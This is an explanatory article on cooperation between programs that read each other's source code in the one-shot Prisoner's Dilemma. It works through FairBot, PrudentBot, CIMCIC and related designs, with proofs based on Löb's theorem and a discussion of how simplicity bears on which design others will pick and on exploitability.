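# Simplicity and exploitation among programs that cooperate conditionally

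## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these numbers and lists three arguments for defecting. The strongest is dominance, meaning that defecting scores exactly one point more whatever the opponent does. Another is that defecting guarantees at least 1, whereas a cooperator may get 0. The remaining argument is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other. A best reply is a choice that no other choice beats, given what the opponent is doing. So two players who reason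 correctly get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating even in a single round. Two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better because it gives each player 2 instead of 1. Howard found this "clearly an unusual argument" and wanted to avoid the questions of free will and backwards causation it raises, so he replaced the people with computer programs and gave each program the other's code to read.

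### The program game

In the new game, each designer first submits a program without seeing the other's. A computer then runs each program with the other's code as input, each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the designers receive the usual payoffs. If the programs are p and q, then p(q) is the move p makes on reading q, and each designer's payoff depends on both p(q) and q(p). A program could run forever without choosing a move, so theorists either allow only programs that always halt or count endless running as a default move, such as defection.

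Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, called the solution of this game a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. Choosing programs is interesting because, as John von Neumann observed, a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

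CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever the opponent's code. If designers could submit only these two programs, the game would be the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot reads the opponent's code and cooperates only if it is an exact copy of its own. R. Preston McAfee described this program in an unpublished 1984 article, Howard found it independently, and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. The names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

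CliqueBot can't contain a complete copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard instead writes the instructions once and then again inside quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, which is true only of an identical text. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC.

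Here is what each program earns (rows) against each opponent (columns):

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose both designers submit CliqueBot. Each gets 2. If one of them switches to any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so the opposing CliqueBot defects. The designer who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither designer gains by switching, and two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium with full cooperation.

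Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, since no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot. The program game adds a good equilibrium, and many others, without removing the bad one. Tennenholtz proved that programs of the CliqueBot kind can support any achievable pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least what the opponent cannot prevent them from getting, which is 1 in this game. Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Filan interviewed in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, gives a lopsided example: one player always cooperates, the other cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the opponent's code is not the agreed one. With the payoffs above, the part-time cooperator averages 2.4 and the full-time cooperator 1.2. The full-time cooperator does poorly but has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would get at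 most 1. With so many equilibria, advising a designer to "submit an equilibrium program" doesn't help much.

Researchers differ on what the game models. Howard wanted to clear up a philosophical puzzle, and Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that trade on the internet for their owners. Oesterheld sees a fairly literal model of a future in which organisations hand decisions to AI systems and publish the systems' code. Barasz and colleagues point out that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and they draw no direct conclusions about people.

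### A comment breaks the clique

If one of the two designers who chose CliqueBot adds a comment to the code, such as the date, the comment doesn't affect what the program does. But the two files are no longer identical, so both programs defect and each designer gets 1 instead of 2. Howard noticed that an extra space has the same effect, and he expected a population of near-identical types that cooperate within a type and defect across types. In Oesterheld's example, one designer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programs follow the same rule, but they defect against each other because their code is different.

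Some repairs help a little. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of the code could vary. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructs a program that cooperates with its "kin", meaning programs derived from a common ancestor, for instance by adding redundant instructions. A program can have infinitely many kin, but they still exclude programs that behave identically and have a different ancestry. Nakayama explains that no comparison could include all of these, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether they behave alike. A designer could also list acceptable partners, but would then have done all the reasoning beforehand.

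A program can instead run its opponent's code to check what it does. When two such programs play each other, neither finishes, because each run of one starts a run of the other.

The remaining approach is to use proof. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The layout of the opponent's code does not affect its decision, and two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this looks as circular as the simulation did.

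### Two things "exploitable" can mean

In this literature, a program exploits its opponent if it defects while the opponent cooperates, so that it gets 3 and the opponent gets 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CooperateBot fails this test. DefectBot passes because it never cooperates, and CliqueBot passes because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, so it passes too, provided that its proofs are sound, meaning that what they prove is true.

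People sometimes also call FairBot naive or a soft touch because it fails to exploit CooperateBot, which is different from being exploited itself. FairBot easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too and gets 2 points, when it could have defected and got 3. PrudentBot is a variant that gets the 3 points, because before cooperating it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and CooperateBot does not.

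| Program | Can a defector cheat it? | Payoff against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | 2 |
| DefectBot | No | 3 |
| CliqueBot | No | 3 |
| FairBot | No | 2 |
| PrudentBot | No | 3 |

FairBot cannot be exploited, but it earns less than it could against CooperateBot, because it cooperates when defecting would earn it more. Whether this is a defect is disputed. FairBot and CooperateBot earn 4 between them, whereas PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and the two earn only 3.

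### Provability, the box and Löb's theorem

FairBot needs a specific proof system. The standard choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which consists of axioms about the whole numbers and the ordinary rules of logic. PA can handle statements about programs because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers. Both "this program outputs 'cooperate' when it reads that one" and "there is a proof in PA of statement P" then become statements of arithmetic. Logicians write the second statement as □P and read the box as "it is provable that". In this notation, FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □(X cooperates with FairBot).

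Everything that PA proves about the whole numbers is true. One might therefore expect PA to prove, for any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true, or □P → P. It does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, the logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. That is Löb's theorem:

> If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

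Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness, but it also gives conditional cooperators a method of proof. To prove a statement P, it is enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. The method is valid, although it seems circular.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, so it is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

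DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot therefore defects against it. This reasoning assumes that PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with anybody. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove this. PrudentBot has to establish how its opponents treat DefectBot, so its definition uses PA+1 for that part.

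FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that no algorithm can always determine whether a statement is provable. A runnable version searches all proofs up to some maximum length and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. If the limit is high enough, cooperation still follows from bounded versions of Löb's theorem, so theorists mostly work with the unbounded FairBot, for which the proofs are simpler.

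### Measures of simplicity

"Simple" has several meanings below. The most straightforward is code length, the number of characters in the program. Two other measures apply to modal agents, which are programs whose action depends only on what one can prove about their opponent's actions. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because its action depends on the exact text of its opponent's code.

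Modal depth is the number of nested layers of "it is provable that" in a program's definition, including the definitions of any programs it refers to. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0 and FairBot has depth 1. PrudentBot has depth 2 because its condition about the consistency of PA puts one "it is provable that" inside another. Rank depends on which of the opponent's actions a program checks. A modal agent of rank 0, such as FairBot, checks only what the opponent does against it. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also checks what the opponent does against DefectBot. For repeated games, theorists usually count a machine's states instead, meaning the internal conditions it can be in. A machine that always defects needs one state, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two.

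Rank and depth can order programs differently. Barasz and colleagues define a family of slow-moving FairBots that all have rank 0, although their depth grows without limit. All of them have a lower rank than PrudentBot, but most have a greater depth.

### Invasion, direct and indirect

Stability can mean an equilibrium between two designers. It can also be defined for a large population of programs that meet at random, where the types that earn more become more common. A new type invades if, while still rare, it earns more on average than the residents.

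Howard's example is a tournament in which five DefectBots and five CliqueBots each play everyone else once. Each DefectBot plays nine games of mutual defection and scores 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 in four games and 1 in five, for a total of 13. CliqueBots also have the advantage when the numbers are unequal. If they are a small share s of a population of DefectBots, they average 1 + s against the residents' 1, so they invade. A few DefectBots among CliqueBots average 1 while the residents get nearly 2, so the DefectBots die out. Nakayama uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and reaches the same conclusion, that only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable in a pool of CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. The same arithmetic keeps out harmless variants, such as a CliqueBot with an added comment, which also gets 1 from nearly everyone it meets. The population therefore keeps whichever version of the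 text arrived first.

Indirect invasion takes two steps. A harmless variant spreads first, and its presence lets in a type that could not have entered before. In a population of FairBots, a lone DefectBot fails because it gets 1 while the residents get 2. A CooperateBot gets 2 from everyone, as the residents do, so nothing selects against it and its share x may drift upwards by chance. A rare DefectBot now averages 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, which exceeds 2 once CooperateBots make up more than half of the population. A rare PrudentBot averages 2 + x, so it outscores FairBot if there are any CooperateBots at all. The FairBots remain unexploitable throughout, and only the mix of programs around them changes.

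### Why simplicity might matter

One reason is coordination. As Oesterheld told Filan, designers who can talk can coordinate easily, because one of them can announce a program and ask the other to submit the same one. Coordination is harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, because there are endlessly many cooperative equilibria and each designer has to guess what the others will guess. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position often settle on whichever option stands out, which he called a focal point. By analogy, a focal design is the one that separate designers expect each other to choose because it stands out, and being the simplest is an obvious way to stand out. CliqueBot shows that a focal idea may not be enough. Its idea, "cooperate with copies", is about as simple as ideas get, but if designers converge on the idea and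 not on the exact text, their programs defect against each other.

The other reason is that complex programs take more work to write, to run, and to check before anyone relies on them. Filan proposed running time as one criterion for a good program equilibrium, and Oesterheld agreed. Barasz and colleagues concede that even bounded versions of the programs that search for proofs might need intractably long computations. Theorists represent all this with a complexity penalty, a deduction from the payoff that grows with a program's depth, length or number of states. With a penalty of 0.01 per level of depth, for example, two FairBots would get 1.99 each and two PrudentBots would get 1.98 each.

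Penalising complexity also gives CooperateBot and DefectBot, the simplest programs of all, an advantage over every conditional cooperator. It is therefore unclear whether a preference for simplicity favours naive designs such as FairBot, which forgo the gain from exploiting unconditional cooperators, and whether those designs are also the socially desirable ones. It is also unclear whether the simplest design that would occur to everybody can withstand defectors, including those that arrive only after CooperateBots have spread.

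## Proofs about the simplest conditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, which is about the most direct way to write "I will if you will" as a program. The central result about FairBot is that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who showed it in an unpublished draft.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

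Suppose two designers each write a FairBot, without sharing code and perhaps in different programming languages. Call the programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA proves each of the following lines, where ∧ means "and":

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This is half of FairBot's definition: a proof that the opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate.
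2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This puts the two parts of line 1 together.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, and each designer gets 2.

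Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would fail and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that FairBot 1 would have to prove that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain.

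The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be "both FairBots cooperate", and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then C". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Suppose that PA proves S. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then C". It also proves that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results, PA proves C. So if S is provable, C is provable, and by line 4, if C is provable, C is true. Hence if S is provable, then C is true. This statement is equivalent to S, and PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA proves S. S is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

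Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection looks just as self-consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and needs none to defect. Critch and colleagues also study its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. When two CUPODs meet, a proof that they defect would cause them to defect, so by Löb's theorem they do defect. Each gets a payoff of 1, although CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot.

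The two designers do not have to choose the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both include everything that PA proves. A proof in PA is therefore enough for either program, and the five lines work as before.

### What protects FairBot, and what it gives up

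The five lines use only half of FairBot's definition. The other half, that it defects when there is no proof, is not needed for the cooperation but is FairBot's only protection against exploitation. As long as PA is sound, no program gets 3 against FairBot, so the most a designer facing it can get is 2. Submitting another FairBot achieves that, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

A consistent proof system is not enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. The FairBot above that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent has a consistent system, assuming PA is consistent, but the system proves something false. When this FairBot plays a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, it immediately proves that its opponent cooperates, and so it cooperates. The opponent defects, because PA is in fact consistent, and gets 3 to FairBot's 0.

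The ordinary FairBot still gets only 2 of the possible 3 against CooperateBot, because PA proves in a few steps that CooperateBot cooperates. But FairBot does exploit some cooperators, since it defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove, and CUPOD is one of these. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would give them 3 and 0. They argued from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD, so the two programs should make opposite moves, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. They saw a gap in this argument, because the swap leaves the proof checker inside each program unchanged. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap with a proof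 system in which the symbols for the two actions play symmetrical roles. Swapping the symbols then turns any proof into another proof of the same length, which makes the symmetry argument valid.

So FairBot does exploit some cooperators. It spares those whose cooperation is easy to prove, and CooperateBot is the easiest of all.

### Definitions that turn out to be FairBot

If designers have to guess what other designers will write, it matters whether "the simplest conditional cooperator" describes only one program. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong, begins with the observation that people keep proposing new definitions of a fair program that turn out to be equivalent to the old one.

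One version of FairBot comes from James Payor. While FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, Payor's version looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates if Payor's version provably does. Write P for "this program cooperates with its opponent" and Q for "the opponent cooperates with this program". FairBot's rule is then P ↔ □Q, and Payor's is P ↔ □(□P → Q). In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented the second rule as a different kind of FairBot, but a follow-up post in July reported that it was the original FairBot.

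Payor's rule makes mutual cooperation much easier to see. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* translates it into a rule about betrayal. A player betrays you if it defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the opponent won't betray it. Fair players never betray anyone. If there is a proof that you cooperate, there is also a proof that you don't defect and therefore don't betray the fair player, so it cooperates with you. When two fair players meet, each can prove that the other is fair and won't betray it, so both cooperate. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, which is needed only to show that the two definitions of fairness agree.

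Critch and colleagues proposed another variant, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which cooperates if it can prove that implication, P → Q. This condition looks weaker than FairBot's. They proved, again by a version of Löb's theorem, that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other.

CIMCIC cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, because "if I cooperate, you cooperate" (P → Q) is trivially true of an opponent that always cooperates. DefectBot never cooperates, so against it P → Q holds only if CIMCIC defects. To cooperate, CIMCIC would therefore have to prove that it defects. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so CIMCIC defects and gets 1. CIMCIC is safe against any opponent because, whenever it cooperates, P is true and PA has proved P → Q, so Q is also true.

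When proofs can have any length, CIMCIC is also equivalent to FairBot. Let P be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates and Q the statement that its opponent does. If PA proves Q, then it proves P → Q. Conversely, if CIMCIC finds a proof of P → Q, it cooperates, and PA can verify that the search succeeds. PA therefore proves P, and from P and P → Q it proves Q, which is what FairBot requires. The two programs can differ only when proof length is limited, because P → Q may have a shorter proof than Q.

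Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent's move depends only on how its opponent behaves, not on how the opponent is written. Two FairBots with different but equivalent definitions therefore cooperate with each other, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

### Four safe formulas at depth 1

A later question in the thread is whether FairBot is the only modal agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. At depth 0 the only modal agents are CooperateBot and DefectBot, so a conditional cooperator needs a depth of at least 1. An agent of rank 0 and depth 1 can base its move on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates (□Q), whether PA proves that the opponent defects (□¬Q), and whether PA proves a contradiction (□⊥). One commenter, who worked on the problem with the AI model Claude, answered that only four rules at this depth are unexploitable,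 and that FairBot's is the only one of them that cooperates with itself. The forum comment lists the four rules without deriving them, but the derivation is short.

There are four situations such an agent can be in:

- PA proves only that the opponent cooperates. Cooperating is safe, because PA is sound.
- PA proves only that the opponent defects. Cooperating is unsafe, and DefectBot is an example.
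- PA proves neither. Cooperating is unsafe again. The program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent is an example: it defects, but PA can't prove this, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.
- PA is inconsistent and proves both. This never happens, so the agent's move here makes no difference to its safety.

A rule says in which of these situations to cooperate, so there are sixteen rules. To be unexploitable, a rule must prescribe defection when PA proves only that the opponent defects and when it proves neither. Twelve rules fail this test, CUPOD's among them, because it cooperates when PA proves neither. The rules that pass are those in the commenter's list:

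| Cooperate when | Formula | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Never | ⊥ | Defects |
| PA is inconsistent | □⊥ | Defects |
| The opponent provably cooperates and PA is consistent | □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | Defects |
| The opponent provably cooperates | □Q | Cooperates |

The rule ⊥ is DefectBot, and □⊥ behaves the same way because PA is consistent. The rule □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent. Although this condition is true, it makes the program defect against a copy of itself. The copy cooperates only if PA is consistent, so a proof in PA that it cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA has no such proof, so each copy's search fails and both defect. The remaining rule, □Q, is FairBot, which cooperates with itself by the five-line argument.

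So the commenter was right about depth 1. Designers who rank modal agents by depth and look for the shallowest one that is safe and can cooperate with itself will all arrive at FairBot. That agreement is useful in a focal design, but it depends on measuring simplicity by depth. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, so this ranking excludes it. Its code would almost certainly be shorter than FairBot's, because it needs only a text comparison, while FairBot needs a proof checker.

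### A rival at depth 2

At depth 2, there is more than one answer. The commenter's counterexample at this depth, P ↔ □□Q, cooperates if and only if it is provable that it is provable that the opponent cooperates. It has rank 0 because its condition concerns only how the opponent acts toward it.

This program cooperates with its copy and is safe against exploitation. Suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with its copy. Then PA also proves that PA proves this, which is the program's condition for cooperating. So if its cooperation is provable, it cooperates. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program cooperates with its copy, and therefore it does. For safety, suppose the program cooperates with some opponent. Then PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. By soundness, PA does prove that the opponent cooperates, and by soundness again,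 the opponent cooperates.

Because PA is sound, □Q and □□Q are always both true or both false, so FairBot's test and the double-box program's test always give the same result, but the two programs differ in how much can be proved about them. Against DefectBot, FairBot defects unless PA is inconsistent, so PA+1 proves that it defects. The double-box program defects against DefectBot unless PA proves its own inconsistency. PA+1 can't rule that out, because doing so would mean proving the consistency of PA+1 itself. The double-box program does defect, but PA+1 can't prove it. PrudentBot requires such a proof, so it cooperates with FairBot and defects against the double-box program. In a reply, the forum user transhumanist atom understander concludes that the double-box program is unexploitable but not provably so.

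Programs with three or more boxes are counterexamples for the same reasons, and so is a FairBot that searches for its proofs in PA+1. PrudentBot also has depth 2. A designer who goes beyond the simplest level therefore has several candidates, and "the next simplest" does not identify a single program to write.

### Copying a simulation of the opponent

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a fair program, ε-grounded FairBot, that uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, say 1%, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting move. The randomness keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

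When two of these programs meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that this method depends on having only two players. A program that simulates n opponents starts n(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than 1 for two or more opponents and a small ε, so the runs multiply instead of dying out.

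Against CooperateBot the program always cooperates and gets 2. Against DefectBot it cooperates by accident with probability ε, so it averages 1 − ε and DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε. With ε at 1%, these are 0.99 and 1.02. The program is therefore exploitable, strictly speaking, but the designer can make the loss as small as they like. Reducing the loss lengthens the chain, since halving ε doubles the average number of runs.

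The leak is too small to tempt an opponent away from cooperation. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p against the ε-grounded FairBot. As long as ε is below 1/2, this rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates. (Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit is 2/3.)

Here is what each of these designs earns against four opponents, assuming unlimited proof search for those that use proofs:

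| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | A copy of itself | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Double-box program | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 | 2 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of them takes the third point from CooperateBot.

### Cooperation between different designs

The entry for the ε-grounded FairBot against FairBot needs an argument because one program runs simulations and the other searches for proofs. Oesterheld gave this argument in a 2022 note. Let E be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and F the statement that FairBot does. FairBot's definition gives □E → F. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so F → E. Together these imply □E → E, and E follows by Löb's theorem. FairBot finds that proof, and both cooperate.

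CIMCIC's proof is even easier when the opponent is the ε-grounded FairBot. CIMCIC needs to prove that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does, which is practically the definition of a program that copies its opponent. The proof takes one step and doesn't use Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues had already proved that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate.

Oesterheld concludes that any two of these three designs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, because no opponent can average a payoff above 2 against any of them. He extends the result to a version of PrudentBot whose test allows for an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot by accident. The result excludes CliqueBot, because it and the other programs defect against each other.

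This makes the coordination problem somewhat easier. Designers who agree on the idea of CliqueBot but write it differently get 1 each. Designers who agree only on the vague idea of "cooperate if the other one does" still get 2 each, even if they disagree about whether to use proofs, conditional proofs or simulations. The idea can't be too vague, however, because CUPOD is also a natural reading of it, and CUPOD's designer gets 0 against FairBot.

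### Proof searches that stop

The results so far are for programs that search for proofs without limit. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that runnable FairBots, which check only proofs of up to k characters, also cooperate with each other if k is large enough.

If k is tiny, say 10 characters, no useful proof fits, and this program defects against everybody, even CooperateBot. Once k is large enough for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, the program cooperates with it. A match between two FairBots is harder, because the proof has to discuss searches of length k and must itself be shorter than k. But writing down k takes only about log k characters, so a proof can mention a search with a limit of a billion characters while being far shorter than that. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that beyond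 some threshold for k, the two programs find the proof and cooperate. Their limits can differ, provided both are large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the main facts about the bounded FairBot in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The proofs show that it is safe, that it cooperates with CooperateBot, and that it cooperates with itself when k is large. Duclaux and colleagues mention that Berns had done the same in 2026 for the modal agents with unlimited search.

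How large k has to be is still unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting small, by writing two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they begin to cooperate. Running time is a separate problem, because a search through all texts in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. But Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a designer can have the program try the standard proof of mutual cooperation first. Two such FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second.

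That shortcut works between programs that resemble each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that proof-based programs run into practical difficulties when the opponent is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. A bounded FairBot defects if it can't find a proof in time, even when its opponent is cooperative.

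## Proofs about what it takes to exploit unconditional cooperators

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot when it could earn 3 by defecting. A program that earns the extra point and still cooperates with FairBot has to distinguish an opponent that always cooperates from one that cooperates only in return. A proof that the opponent cooperates doesn't distinguish them, because PA proves it of both. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to distinguish them by whether they cooperate with DefectBot.

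### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if X passes both of these tests:

- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Write P for "PrudentBot cooperates with X", Q for "X cooperates with PrudentBot" and R for "X cooperates with DefectBot". The rule is then

> P ↔ □Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬R)

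The second half expresses the DefectBot test in terms of PA alone, because PA+1 proves ¬R exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then ¬R".

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. Its moves against the other programs take a little more work.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 proves only true statements, so it cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

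DefectBot fails the cooperation test, so PrudentBot defects against it too. PA+1 can prove this, as it can for FairBot.

The match with FairBot goes as follows:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, because checking a finished proof is mechanical.
3. PA therefore proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test. Against FairBot, then, PrudentBot's rule reduces to "cooperate if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".
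4. This is FairBot's own rule, so the Löbian argument for two FairBots applies, and both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself by the same four steps, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld used the same reasoning to show that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate.

### Why PA is too weak for the DefectBot test

If PrudentBot is simplified to use PA for both tests, it has depth 1 but no longer cooperates with FairBot, because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The simplified program doesn't cooperate with a copy of itself either, for the same reason.

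The simplified program defects against every modal agent, though Barasz and colleagues mention only that it stops cooperating with itself. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so all of a modal agent's provability conditions would hold and the agent would make the same move against every opponent. Suppose some modal agent passed both tests. PA would then prove that the agent cooperates with one program and defects against another. This can happen only if PA is consistent, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Against modal agents, the simplified program therefore acts like DefectBot but takes much longer to run, though it can still cooperate with programs that recognise particular texts.

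The same obstacle came up in the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, which propose a PrudentBot that works out what its opponent would do given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and given a proof that PrudentBot defects. It turned out that this program couldn't establish the right facts about FairBot, because it needed to assume consistency inside the imagined situation as well as outside it.

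### The four programs against one another

In each cell below, the row program's payoff comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot differ only in the CooperateBot column. PrudentBot gets the most any program can get against each of the four: 3 from CooperateBot, 1 from DefectBot, and 2 from each of the unexploitable cooperators. Two PrudentBots therefore form a program equilibrium, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot. If these four were the only programs and there were no penalty for complexity, a designer would have no reason to prefer FairBot.

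### PrudentBot has to mention a third program

PrudentBot's definition refers to DefectBot, which isn't playing in the match. Barasz and colleagues found this clumsy and asked whether an agent of rank 0, which considers only how its opponent treats it, could do as well. They proved that none can, because any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Because the agent X has rank 0, its move is given by some formula φ applied to a single statement, "the opponent cooperates with X".

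1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X's move against it is φ(⊤), where ⊤ stands for a statement that is trivially true.
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By assumption PA does prove this, and it can verify that it does.
3. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with X. As far as PA is concerned, this statement is equivalent to ⊤, so X's move against FairBot is also φ(⊤).
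4. X makes the same move against both programs. It cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

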